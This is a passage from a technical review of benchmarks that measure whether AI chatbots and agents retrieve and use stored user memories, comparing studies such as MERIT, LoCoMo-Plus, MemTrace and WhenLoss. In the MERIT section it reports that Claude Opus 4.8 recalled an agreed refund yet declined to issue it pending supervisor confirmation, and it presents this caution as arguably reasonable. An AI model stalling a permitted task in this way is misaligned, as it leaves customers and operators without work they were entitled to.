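| Therapy and emotional | 14% | 32% | 38% | 47% | 71% |
| Neutral | 22% | 34% | 58% | 52% | 57% |
| Fits a stereotype of the persona | 20% | 38% | 55% | 65% | 66% |
| Defies a stereotype of the persona | 11% | 32% | 64% | 56% | 67% |

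Claude's figures are highest for health and therapy, where the overall figures are lowest. The overall pattern comes largely from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers for 13 of the 16 systems. Feng and colleagues argue that health facts take more reasoning to apply, because a model has to connect pollen with picnics, whereas a liking for a cuisine directly suggests a restaurant. If so, a stronger model should make such connections more often, which fits Claude's results.

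### Whether the model had the preference in view

A system that recalls a preference in one session may not retrieve it in another. Mem0 runs a new search of its store for each request, and "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" is a much better query for finding an allergy than a request to plan a picnic. For the 12 systems that search, the utilisation rate therefore reflects both failures to find a preference and failures to use it.

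To separate them, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rerun the 722 scenarios that Mem0 had failed despite passing the recall question. They first gave the model the original conversation containing the preference. They also tried stating the preference in a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

- In 31% of the cases, the model acted on the preference once it had the conversation. They call these retrieval failures.
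- In 53%, it acted only when it had the plain sentence. They call these comprehension failures.
- In 16%, it did not act even then. They call these application failures.

Only the 16% are clear cases in which a model had the fact in plain words and still didn't use it. They amount to about 117 of the roughly 1,800 preferences that Mem0 recalled across the three versions, or 6.5%. The true share is probably higher, because a sentence is easier to act on alone than among other memories. The categories also depend on the rerun results, not on what Mem0 retrieved. If Mem0 had returned the allergy among a dozen other facts and the model hadn't used it, but then acted on it in a rerun with the conversation alone, the case would count as a retrieval failure.

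### Whether every unused preference is an error

The scenarios vary in how much the preference matters. A chatbot that recommends peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy has plainly made a mistake. In another scenario, a user who enjoys virtual-reality games has $600 to refresh a gaming setup in a small studio flat and asks what to prioritise. Recommending a good chair or monitor would be sensible, but the judge would fail the answer if it did not reflect the user's interest in virtual reality.

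A reply can also fail under the judge's rule because the model's standard advice is already good. If the model without memory suggests antihistamines for any spring picnic, a reply with memory that also suggests them fails because it shows no difference, even though the advice suits the user.

Feng and colleagues checked the judge. Human graders mostly agreed with it, and hiding which reply came from the system with memory changed only 5% of its verdicts, equally in both directions. The researchers also inspected 100 scenarios by hand to see whether taking account of the preference would visibly change the reply. These checks are good evidence that the judge could detect a preference's influence, but they don't show whether a reply without that influence would have served the user badly.

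An agent should sometimes ignore a relevant memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents defer too much to what they remember about a user, includes cases where a user's tolerance for uncertainty should not determine a decision that affects a group. It also allows a memory to change how an agent presents a factual answer, but not the answer itself. Developers who aim for a 100% utilisation rate could therefore cause harm by making agents use memories too readily.

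The results for explicit health preferences are the strongest evidence of a real problem, because a user who has stated a medical condition usually wants advice that allows for it. Claude acted on 87.5% of the preferences it recalled, Mem0 on 58% and GPT-4o-mini with the full history on 10%.

### Cues that share no wording with the later message

Embedding retrieval and BM25 both depend on some resemblance between the request and the stored text. In *Locomo-Plus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed as much of that resemblance as they could. In one example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new television series. A helpful answer depends on the exam, but the question shares almost no words with the earlier remark.

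To build the 401 cases in their benchmark, LoCoMo-Plus, they had language models write two-line exchanges, each containing a cue, such as the remark about the exam. People removed the cues that were not worth remembering. For each remaining cue, a model wrote a later message, called the trigger, which had to avoid the cue's nouns and verbs. The researchers filtered out pairs that BM25 or an embedding model scored as similar, and had people check that a helpful reply to each remaining trigger required the cue. Finally, they inserted each cue and its trigger into a long LoCoMo conversation, with unrelated turns between them.

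An LLM judge marked a reply correct if it acknowledged the cue or adapted to it, and wrong if it was generic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, only 26.1%, although it received the whole conversation and scored 71.8% on the ordinary LoCoMo questions. GPT-4o scored 21.1% with the whole conversation, 17.2% with the best of three memory systems and 15.6% with the best of three kinds of embedding retrieval.

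The poor results for retrieval are partly due to the test's design, since the instructions for writing triggers called for messages that similarity-based search could not connect to the cue. The results with the whole conversation are more informative because the cue was always in the context window. But LoCoMo-Plus has no recall question for each cue, so its results can't show whether a model failed to recall the exam or could recall it but didn't recognise its relevance.

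The standard for a correct reply is also demanding. Many triggers are remarks rather than requests. In one case, a user says that their boss yelled at them for a mistake and that they feel hollow. Weeks later, the user mentions redesigning the workflow to prevent the same mistake and asking two coworkers to double-check it. "That sounds like a sensible precaution" would be a good reply, but the judge would probably mark it as generic. The low scores therefore measure how seldom models connect the later remark to the earlier one, and only some of the failures would leave a user with bad advice.

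Li, Guo and colleagues emphasise the gap between a system's two scores, which was 45.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap is a poor measure of quality, because a system can have a small one by doing badly on both tests. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 42.2% and 10.8%, a gap of only 31.4 points.

Later systems designed for this kind of connection do much better, though the size of the gain is uncertain. *T-Mem* (2026) describes a system that stores associations in advance to help it find a memory from a request that looks unrelated. The system scored 80.3% on LoCoMo, and the reported gap of 5.5 points between the two benchmarks implies about 75% on LoCoMo-Plus. When *Madeleine* (2026) repeated the test with T-Mem's released code and GPT-4o as the answering model, the score was 51.9%. *JustMem* (2026) reports 62.6% for its own system and 31.7% for the strongest competitor.

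The repeat of T-Mem also separates finding the cue from using it. When the system retrieved ten scenes, the relevant one was among them in 70.1% of cases, so in at least 18% of all cases the system found the cue but its reply still failed. With three scenes, it found the cue in 40.4% of cases and scored 41.4%. Retrieving ten scenes instead of three raised the share of cues found by about 30 points, but the share of correct replies by only about 10.

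### Checking the action instead of the reply

A judge's view of whether a reply "adapts" to a memory is always open to dispute. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) avoids this problem with MERIT, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to change a small simulated world and a program checks the result. The agent issues refunds in customer support, changes configurations in IT operations or books rooms as a personal assistant.

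The tasks come in sequences of four to six sessions, which Mishra and Mishra call episodes. In one kind of sequence, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer says not to issue it yet. This session plants the fact. In a later session the customer may change the amount, for example from $40 to $55. The probe is a session in which the agent has to issue the refund without being told the amount. The program then checks whether the database contains a $55 refund.

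An agent could pass without memory if the amount were available elsewhere. An automatic leak check therefore confirms that the amount doesn't appear in the probe's instructions or the initial database. It also requires every such value in a sequence to be unique, so that an agent can't find the right number attached to another task. Mishra and Mishra added a rule that gives credit only for changes made during the probe, because some agents had issued refunds too early, in the planting session, which made later probes pass before the agent had done anything in them.

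These safeguards worked. Agents without memory completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't depend on earlier sessions, but none of the tasks that did. Any success on the dependent tasks therefore had to come from memory.

Mishra and Mishra compared five kinds of memory: full transcripts of earlier sessions, embedding retrieval, a summary that a model rewrites after each session, a fact store that overwrites old values, and a hybrid of the fact store and embedding retrieval. They built these themselves, so the results don't apply directly to products such as Mem0.

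They then looked at cases in which the retrieved text contained the correct values. A program called a tracer checked whether those values appeared in the agent's tool calls:

ignore rate = 1 − (cases in which the agent used the correct values / cases in which it had them)

With embedding retrieval and updated facts, GPT-4.1-mini had the correct value in 55 sessions and used it in 30 of them, an ignore rate of 0.45. With so few sessions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

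### Whether the agents ignored the value

In many of these sessions, the search had returned the old and new values together, with nothing to indicate which was later. The word "ignore" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the agent paid no attention to the fact. Mishra and Mishra found that agents sometimes picked the old value, averaged the two or asked the user. An agent that reads "$40" and "$55" with no dates and issues $40 has used its memory but chosen the wrong value. An agent that asks which amount is current has arguably done the right thing.

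Other results from MERIT support this interpretation. Full transcripts also contain both the old and current values, but in order, and with them the same model completed 95% to 100% of the updated-fact tasks. It could therefore identify the current value when it saw the sequence of events. The fact store, which keeps only the latest value, reached 75% to 100%. Adding embedding retrieval to the fact store brought the old values back, and success fell to between 50% and 80%. Most of the 0.45 therefore seems to come from a fault in the search results, which gave the model conflicting evidence.

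The tracer may also have missed values that the agent reformatted before using, because it searched only for exact matches. A person labelled 100 sessions without seeing the tracer's results and agreed with it on 93. In the other seven, the tracer had marked a value as unused but the person judged that the agent had used it. Mishra and Mishra report a kappa of 0.63 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce). That would fit a sample in which the tracer marked 14 sessions as unused, so the person probably reversed half of those labels. If half of the 25 values counted as unused were also used, the ignore rate would fall to about 0.23.

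The database checks suggest a smaller correction. With embedding retrieval, the agent completed 70%, 35% and 45% of the updated-fact tasks in the three domains. If each domain had 20 such tasks, as the published percentages suggest, the agent completed 30 in total, which matches the number of values the tracer counted as used. In that case, few of the other 25 values can have been successes that the tracer missed, unless the database check also failed to recognise reformatted values.

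Recognising that a fact has changed and acting on the change are separate abilities. *STALE* (2026) tests both with 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly makes an earlier memory out of date. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes the test's three kinds of question: one asks whether the old memory still holds, another assumes it does to see if the model objects, and the third asks for a plan or recommendation that should reflect the new situation. Models that recognised an outdated memory did not always apply the new one.

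### Combining several facts

In another set of MERIT tasks, nothing changes but the agent needs several facts at once, such as the place, day and time for a dinner booking. With full transcripts, the agent completed 100% of these tasks in IT operations and 95% as a personal assistant. In customer support it completed only 60%, and its ignore rate reached 0.50.

The transcripts contained every fact and no fact had changed, so neither a failed search nor an outdated value can explain those failures. According to Mishra and Mishra, the agents tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the task and leave out the rest. The ignore rate doesn't reflect this partial use, because an agent that used two facts out of three counts the same as one that used none.

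The fact store did better in customer support, scoring 80%. Models seem to act more reliably on a short list of facts than on the conversations they came from, as with Mem0 in Feng and colleagues' test. But in IT operations, the fact store completed only 40% of the tasks that needed several facts, because the model that extracted the facts had missed some. These results don't conflict with evidence that retrieval causes most errors on LoCoMo, because it is clear from each LoCoMo question what to look for.

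### Results with other models

Mishra and Mishra repeated the tests with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran GPT-4.1-mini three times. GPT-4.1-mini continued to write the memories in every case, so only the model that acted on them changed. The table gives the share of updated-fact tasks completed in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order:

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini (average of three runs) |
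|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 90%, 95%, 30% | 70%, 45%, 60% | 70%, 38%, 37% |
| Rewritten summary | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 100% | 98%, 80%, 100% |
| Fact store | 100%, 100%, 70% | 100%, 100%, 90% | 93%, 90%, 90% |
| Full transcripts | 100% in all three | 100% in all three | 100% in all three |

Embedding retrieval did badly in at least one area with every model, but the area differed between models. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. In customer support, GPT-4.1-mini completed 45%, 90% and 75% of the tasks in its three runs, so a single run could have made embedding retrieval look good or bad. The ignore rate of 0.45 also comes from a single run of one small model, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

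Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Sonnet 5 only on updated facts in customer support, and found the same pattern. The model completed 75% of the tasks with embedding retrieval, 90% with the hybrid, and all of them with full transcripts, a summary or the fact store.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of tasks even with full transcripts, for a different reason. It often quoted the right refund and then declined to issue it. It noted that the only source for the new amount was its own messages repeating what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor to confirm. A careful employee might do the same, since a customer who tries to increase an agreed refund over several conversations could be attempting fraud. MERIT records these refusals as failed tasks, even though the agent had found and considered the fact. Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's score with its own result on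 full transcripts, which would keep readers from mistaking this caution for a memory failure.

### Newer agents and longer histories

More recent tests use much longer histories. For *DolphinBench*, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) simulated several years of messages from a startup chief executive, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager, about 500,000 tokens for each, and gave agents 600 tasks. In one, the executive is out early and wants a small latte for pickup, and a remark in an old session means the agent has to order it from Blue Bottle. Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.6-Luna completed it twice with the relevant messages and failed it twice without them.

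GPT-5.6-Luna completed 59.2% to 70.7% of the tasks with a full memory system, depending on which one it used. It had passed every task when given the right messages, so it was capable of doing the 29% or more that it failed. The agent either didn't find the right messages or found them among others and didn't use them. DolphinBench has no recall questions, so its results don't show which. Claude Sonnet 5 completed only 26.3% to 35.8%, but this is not a fair comparison of the two models because Sonnet ran in different agent software and the tasks were selected to be ones GPT-5.6-Luna could solve. The best result came from Mem0, where all three authors work.

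A model can do well on questions about remembered facts but poorly on tasks that require acting on them. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents with nearly perfect scores on tests such as LoCoMo did poorly when they had to apply what they had learned in earlier tasks to later ones. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) makes a similar point about requests that leave out details a tool needs, where the agent must infer what to look for.

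In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, over ten simulated days of conversation, with the model rewriting its own memory every night. Afterwards it answered 76% of factual questions correctly. Zou also planted 12 facts about the user in each of three histories and gave the model new tasks where those facts mattered. The model acted on 64% of the facts when the task resembled the earlier conversations and 53% when the task was of a different kind. Without the nightly rewriting, when the memory held only as many of the latest messages as would fit, it acted on 8%.

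The 76% and the 64% don't give a utilisation rate, because the factual questions concerned other parts of the history. The planted facts were also never stated as instructions. One user, for example, only ever has about 15 minutes at a time. The model had to infer this from separate conversations, including one in which the user had run out of time and left a plant half repotted. It should then have divided new jobs into short parts. When it produced one long plan instead, it may have failed to use the fact, or it may have recorded only that a plant needed repotting.

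## Studies that trace a wrong answer to the stage that caused it

When a chatbot fails to take account of something the user said earlier, its reply seldom shows which stage of the pipeline caused the failure. Several groups have tried to identify the stage, and two reached opposite conclusions. Yuan and colleagues blamed retrieval. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when systems failed, the evidence had been retrievable about ten times more often than it had been missing, so they blamed the way the systems used it.

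Much of this contradiction arises because the two groups define a retrieval failure differently. They also asked different kinds of questions, some of which are much harder to answer even when the evidence is available.

### Three write strategies and three search methods

Yuan and colleagues combined each of their three write strategies with three ways of searching the store, and tested all nine combinations on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. GPT-5-mini wrote the memories and the answers. Two of the search methods were embedding retrieval and BM25. The third, a hybrid, took the ten best entries from each and had GPT-5.2 pick the final five. An LLM judge scored the answers:

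| What the system stored | Embedding retrieval | BM25 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

The original text beat extracted facts with every search method, even though storing it required no model. It lost only to summaries, and only with BM25, possibly because a summary puts more of the relevant words in one entry.

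Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters far more than the write strategy. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with BM25 to 77.2% with the hybrid, a difference of 20 points. They put the effect of the write strategy at 3 to 8 points, but their own grid gives about 8 points for two of the search methods and 13 for BM25. Most of the 20 points also comes from BM25 doing badly, since moving from embedding retrieval to the hybrid added only 3 to 5 points. A developer who stores extracted facts and already uses embedding retrieval would gain slightly more by keeping the original text (5.7 points) than by adding hybrid search (5.1).

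The judge also sorted the wrong answers into three groups:

- In a retrieval failure, the retrieved entries did not contain enough information to answer.
- In a utilisation failure, at least one retrieved entry was relevant but the answer was still wrong.
- In a hallucination, the answer contradicted the retrieved entries.

Across the nine combinations, retrieval failures made up 11% to 46% of all questions, utilisation failures 4% to 8%, and hallucinations about 1%.

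The first group includes facts that the write step never stored. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not measure losses at writing separately, but their results allow a rough estimate. Verbatim storage loses nothing at writing, so its retrieval failures, 11.4% with the hybrid search, must be failures to find something that was stored. The figures for extracted facts and summaries were 15.1% and 18.2%. If the search worked equally well on all three stores, the write step caused about a quarter of the "retrieval failures" for extracted facts and over a third for summaries. That assumption may not hold, since five summaries cover much more of a conversation than five chunks of three turns.

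The second group is also loosely defined. If a question needs three facts and the search returns only one, a wrong answer counts as a utilisation failure even though the model never received the other two.

Human annotators labelled 200 of the wrong answers and counted 39 utilisation failures, compared with the judge's 31. The judge had called 16 of those 39 retrieval failures, and had made the opposite mistake seven times. Correcting for this would raise the share of utilisation failures by about a quarter, but retrieval failures would still be much more common.

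### Asking about one fact in several ways

Long and colleagues built their test from the simulated conversations in HaluMem. The test covers 20 users and 835 items, of which 635 are facts about the users. The other 200 support questions about things the user never mentioned, or questions with a false premise. The researchers asked about each fact at up to eight points as the conversation grew, and in three forms. For example, they would ask what a user's job is now, what it was earlier and how it has changed.

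The study tested 13 configurations. Three were models that read the whole history. The other ten searched or managed a memory store and passed what they found to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answer. For five of the systems, the table compares average accuracy at the first two points with average accuracy at the last two. HippoRAG-v2 searches a graph built from the text, and Mem-T uses a model trained to manage its own memory.

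| System | Current state | Earlier state | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, full history | 69% → 33% | 66% → 44% | 49% → 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 66% → 40% | 60% → 47% | 32% → 11% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 70% → 45% | 68% → 51% | 33% → 13% |
| Mem-T | 59% → 40% | 60% → 47% | 47% → 20% |
| Mem0 | 50% → 32% | 38% → 30% | 10% → 8% |

By the end of the conversation, every system did worst on questions about change, and none got more than 20% of them right. To answer such a question, a system has to find at least two statements, put them in order and describe the difference. It can have both a user's old job and the new one in memory and still fail to do this.

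The size of the fall is less certain. A fact enters the test only after the user has mentioned it, so the early and late questions cover different sets of facts. Some facts had probably not changed yet at the early points, which would make those questions easier. The scoring is also least reliable for questions about how a changed fact had developed. When a second model regraded 200 answers, it disagreed with the first about correctness in 11% of all cases, but in six of the 24 answers (25%) to these questions.

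### What "reachable" means

To find out why systems failed, Long and colleagues tested whether a simple embedding search of their own could find the session containing the evidence for each of 300 questions. It missed the session for 21 questions. Of the remaining 279, the system had originally answered 59 correctly and 220 wrongly, and the tenfold figure is the ratio of 220 to 21. Each of the 13 systems answered between 69% and 88% of the 279 questions wrongly.

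They then ran an open-book test, giving GPT-4o-mini the evidence directly. For each system, it correctly answered 80% to 84% of the questions that the system had failed even though the evidence was reachable. On a separate set of 120 hard questions, accuracy rose from 0–34%, depending on the type of question, to 80–85%. Most of the questions were therefore answerable from evidence in the history.

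Neither test shows that the failing system had the evidence in its prompt. The search was a separate program, and its results for the 279 questions applied to every system, whatever that system had stored or retrieved. The search also only had to find the right session, which is a whole conversation. A system that retrieves a few passages could pick the right session and still miss the sentence containing the evidence.

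Mem0 failed 234 of the 279 questions, and all 234 were counted as failures despite reachable evidence. But many of the facts needed to answer them were probably never in its store. Mem0 keeps extracted facts instead of sessions, and when Chen and colleagues tested it on HaluMem, it correctly stored only 43% of the facts it should have. The two groups set Mem0 up differently, so the 43% can't be used to calculate how many facts were missing in the first test.

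Long and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the session is "only a weak precondition" for using the evidence, and that the tenfold ratio is directional because it depends on the retriever.

A memory system may fail to retrieve a stored fact when it is needed, even if it can find that fact when asked directly. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most of the memory systems tested answered a direct request for a fact almost perfectly after 38 intervening sessions. When a request depended on the same fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model's context in at most 12% of cases, and in some runs in under 1%. One system recalled a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. Someone who used the direct question to test whether the fact was reachable would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored it, when the fact had never reached the model's context.

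### One failure with two labels

Suppose the birthday planner asks why they missed the April dinner. The chatbot cannot answer, because the write step stored "user cancelled three dinners this spring" and left out the train strike. The search and the answering model both worked correctly. Yuan and colleagues' rules would still class this as a retrieval failure, because the retrieved entries lacked the detail, and Long and colleagues' rules would class it as a failure of use, because a separate search of the original chats would find the April chat.

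Studies also interpret the open-book test differently. When giving the model the original conversation fixed a reply, Feng and colleagues called the case a retrieval failure. Long and colleagues treat much the same recovery as a sign that the system had failed to use available evidence. Supplying the evidence by hand removes several obstacles at once, including a poor search, a lossy summary and distracting text, so we can't tell from a recovery which of them caused the error.

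Definitions don't explain everything, because Long and colleagues also have evidence of real failures of use. Three of their systems had the whole history in the prompt, so the model received all the reachable evidence, but they answered only 47 to 55 of the 279 questions correctly. "Use" here includes finding a few sentences in a very long text, which is itself a kind of search, but no external component can be at fault.

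The questions with a false premise provide a second piece of evidence. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, Mem0 corrected the premise in only 15% of cases and mostly replied that it did not know. Yet in a check of 40 such questions from one user, the top three results included a highly relevant fact for 32 of them. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash and left the memory unchanged, the share of corrections rose to 60%, which shows that GPT-4o-mini had often failed to use facts the memory supplied.

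The stage that fails also depends on the kind of question. Most LoCoMo questions are about something a speaker said, so a model that has the right entry can usually repeat it. Questions about change or false premises need more work after the search. *MemSyco-Bench*, which tests whether an agent can judge how far a memory should influence its answer, found that 61% to 62% of errors in Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the relevant memory had been retrieved. But the systems differed when a memory conflicted with other evidence. On those questions, 74% of A-Mem's cases were wrong answers after a successful search, while 96% of LightMem's were wrong answers after a failed one.

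### Percentages of what?

Published failure rates also have different denominators. Yuan and colleagues' best combination, original text with hybrid search, had 11.4% retrieval failures, 6.2% utilisation failures and 1.2% hallucinations. The same utilisation failures are:

- 6.2% of all questions
- 33% of wrong answers (6.2 out of 18.8)
- 7% of the questions that were not retrieval failures (6.2 out of 88.6)

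All three are correct. A writer could cite the first to argue that models nearly always use what they retrieve, or the second to argue that a third of all errors come from not using it.

None of these figures is directly comparable with the 45% ignore rate that Mishra and Mishra measured. The 7% is closest, because both leave out cases where the search failed. But Mishra and Mishra counted only the 55 sessions in which the retrieved text contained every value the agent needed, while the 88.6% includes cases where the search found just one of several relevant entries. Mishra and Mishra also counted an agent as ignoring the value if it asked the customer which refund was current, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted only wrong answers. Mishra and Mishra's agents had to choose between old and new values in order to act, which is harder than repeating a fact. Feng and colleagues calculated their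 utilisation rate over the preferences a system can recall in a separate session.

Yuan and colleagues also count memories as "ignored" when the answer to a question is the same with and without them, which happened for 7% to 29% of questions. This share is easy to mistake for the rate at which a model disregards useful memories. It was highest when the search was worst, since five irrelevant entries give a model no reason to change its answer.

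*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports enough detail to work out all three shares. FLAN-T5-large, a small, older model, answered 300 questions with room for only five facts. The needed fact reached the model in 47.3% of cases, and in 12.7% of all cases the model received the fact but still answered wrongly. The paper attributes five in six failures to missing facts, but four in five is closer, because the model answered 1.7% of the questions correctly without the needed fact.

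| Failures despite available evidence | Of all questions | Of wrong answers | Of questions with evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (original text, hybrid search) | 6% | 33% | 7% |
| *What Should an Agent Remember?* | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| Long and colleagues (300 questions) | 73% | 91% | 79% |

The last column still mixes three meanings of "available": not judged a retrieval failure, present in the prompt, and findable by a separate search. The gap between 6% and 73% in the first column reflects harder questions and a much looser test of whether the system had the evidence. Different denominators can't explain it, since both figures are shares of all questions.

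### Measuring the write step separately

Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, reached a third verdict and blamed writing. They gave the same model three different inputs for each question: the exact passages that contain the answer, everything in the memory store, or only what the search returned. Two differences then locate the loss:

write loss = score with the exact passages − score with the whole store

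retrieval loss = score with the whole store − score with the retrieved entries

On 500 questions from LongMemEval, with a store limited to 5,000 tokens, four of the six existing designs tested clearly lost more at writing than at retrieval. Storing the original text did worst, the reverse of the result from Yuan and colleagues, who set no limit on storage. The limit explains the difference, because the conversations averaged 121,000 tokens and the store could hold only about 4% of one, deleting the oldest text to make room.

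The verdict also changed with the size of the store. The table gives losses in percentage points, averaged over three answering models:

| Size of store | Summaries: write loss | Summaries: retrieval loss | Original text: write loss | Original text: retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 21 | 5 | 40 | 3 |
| 5,000 tokens | 9 | 6 | 31 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 4 | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| 20,000 tokens | 2 | 8 | 17 | 6 |

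The same summarising system failed mainly at writing when its store was small and mainly at retrieval when its store was large. Yu and colleagues saw a similar ranking of designs on LoCoMo, where the design that stored original text lost 32 points at the writing stage with a store of 2,000 tokens. A developer who looks up a design's weakest stage in a paper therefore also needs to check how much the design was allowed to store.

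This method has no category for failures to use retrieved evidence. Even with the exact passages, the three models averaged only 53%, and neither loss includes the other 47 points. Some of those points come from strict scoring, which required the reply to contain the reference answer word for word, and some from models that had the evidence and still answered incorrectly. The write loss can also include errors caused by format, if a model processes summaries less accurately than dialogue, so Yu and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

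### Replacing one stage at a time

A more direct way to find the cause is to correct one stage and see whether the answer recovers. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, did this for a system that remembers both text and images, run by a small model with 4 billion parameters. It failed 467 of 1,711 questions. The researchers replaced the output of each stage with a correct version, and could trace 394 of the failures to a stage:

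- retrieval: 34%
- writing: 18%
- updating an existing record: 10%
- answering: the remaining 38%

Answering was thus the largest single source of the traced failures, although most of them began earlier. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, failures at answering make up about 9% of all questions and 32% of wrong answers, close to the 6% and 33% that Yuan and colleagues report for their best combination. The two studies used quite different methods and got similar results, but their data and models differ too much for this to count as confirmation. Garg and colleagues, who also attribute each error to the earliest step that lost a fact, found no reasoning errors in the sample they checked by hand.

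Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in the memory of a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, using questions it had answered correctly. In 133 cases, they changed a stored fact to a plausible wrong value. As a control, they also ran each case with an edit that only reordered the sentences. The model answered wrongly in 45% of cases with the false value and 2% with the control edit. Where no other record held the correct fact, the difference was 68 percentage points.

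In 97% of those wrong answers, the model quoted the altered record as its evidence. The answer then looks well supported, which makes errors at the writing stage hard to diagnose. When the researchers asked the model to check its answer without telling it whether it was right, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. When told that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage.

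The same could happen with an unjustified trait. If a chatbot plans a quiet evening because its memory contains "user avoids social events", the plan would match the memory, and only a comparison with the original chats would reveal the mistake. Yuan and colleagues didn't give their judge the original conversation either, but they did give it the correct answer, which would often have exposed a false record.

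### Following an error through the log

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated paper also called *MemTrace*, record every step a memory system takes and work out which one first went wrong. They add short logging statements to the system's code and turn the log into a graph that links each operation, such as extracting facts or running a search, to the texts it read and produced. If a system rewrites a memory five times, the graph keeps every version.

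The aim is to find the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation is decisive if it made an error, everything it depended on was correct, and the final answer would have been right if its output had been correct and all later steps had worked perfectly. This definition is hard to use as a procedure, because correcting an early memory and rerunning hundreds of later exchanges would take a great deal of computation, and a later step might fail anyway.

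To find the faulty operation, a language model acts as an investigator. It is given the question, the correct answer and up to eight original messages that a search picked as likely to contain the evidence. The investigator starts with the earliest message and checks the operations that used it. If they worked correctly, it moves on to the texts they produced, and continues until it finds an error. For the missed April dinner, it would start from the message about the train strike and find that the system stored the strike correctly. It would then reach the update that replaced the April cancellation with the May one, identify that update as the error, and stop.

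The researchers also built a simpler version that searches the log for keywords. As a baseline, they gave a model the last 600,000 tokens of the log in one piece.

#### How often it finds the right operation

Deng and colleagues collected 1,514 failures from four systems: a model that reads the history, a search over the original text, Mem0, and EverMemOS, which uses a more elaborate search. Three people independently examined each case until they had 40 genuine failures per system, 160 in all. They discarded 67 of the 230 cases they examined (29%) because the benchmark's answer was incorrect or its evidence didn't support the answer. The benchmarks included LoCoMo and LongMemEval, so other studies that sort failures on these tests have probably attributed some of the benchmarks' mistakes to a stage of the pipeline.

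With GPT-5.4 as the investigator, the methods identified the faulty operation in these shares of cases:

| Method | Full history | Search over original text | Mem0 | EverMemOS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 0% | 53% | 5% | 18% | 19% |
| Following the graph | 20% | 66% | 59% | 8% | 38% |
| Keyword search of the log | 8% | 88% | 55% | 35% | 46% |

Both new methods clearly beat the baseline, but even the better one found the faulty operation less than half the time. Following the graph worked best where errors tended to start early, as in Mem0. Keyword search tended to jump to the last steps, which helped where most errors were in retrieval or answering. Without the full-history system, following the graph found 44% of the faulty operations. This rose to 58% when the investigator also received the exact source messages and a description of the pipeline.

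People find the task hard too. Pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of the cases before discussing them, so some of the investigator's "errors" may be defensible. The method also needs the correct answer, which a company rarely has when a real user complains.

Deng and colleagues had a model write a report on Mem0's typical failures from the results, and several of those failures resemble the dinner example. One user, Dave, went to two car shows, but Mem0 treated the second visit as an update of the first and kept only one. In another case, it replaced "Has a new tennis racket from a sports store downtown" with a note that the user was working on their tennis with a new racket, and so lost the record of where the racket came from. The researchers warn that some details in the report may be inaccurate because the tracing is imperfect.

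#### Using the findings to revise prompts

They also tested whether the findings could improve Mem0, which uses three prompts to extract facts, update memories and answer questions. In each of three rounds, the investigator traced the failures on one LoCoMo conversation, and GPT-5.4 rewrote only the prompts involved in the faulty operations. Mem0's accuracy on seven other conversations rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. When GPT-5.4 was given only the answering step of each failure and rewrote all three prompts, accuracy fell to 44.73%.

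The gain suggests that a tracer can be useful even if it often misses the exact operation, since here it only had to identify the right one of three prompts often enough. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of tracing. The version without tracing had to rewrite the extraction and update prompts with no record of what those steps had done, so it was likely to make them worse. A fairer test would have given that version a random sample of extraction and update steps from the same failed cases.

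## Trials of repairs and their side effects

Deng, Zhong and colleagues made Mem0 more accurate by revising prompts with the help of error tracing, but a higher accuracy score doesn't show which kind of memory failure became rarer. Other repairs target one failure, such as treating a guess about a user as a fact or failing to find the evidence needed to answer a question. A repair for one failure can make another worse. A chatbot that used its memories more readily might take account of Ines's peanut allergy when planning the menu, but it would also act more often on a mistaken memory such as "user avoids social events".

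### Keeping guesses apart from facts

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, describe a memory system that gives every stored claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Uncertain claims enter the store as hypotheses, and the system promotes them to facts if their score reaches 0.80. A model sorts each new hypothesis into one of two classes:

- An explicit event restates something the user said or did. It starts with a score between 0.60 and 0.70.
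- A latent inference is a trait, mood or hidden goal that the model has deduced. It starts between 0.50 and 0.59.

In the dinner example, "cancelled a dinner in March because a child was sick" would be an explicit event, and "avoids social events" would be a latent inference.

For each new message, the system retrieves the ten most relevant memories and calculates how surprising the message is in light of them:

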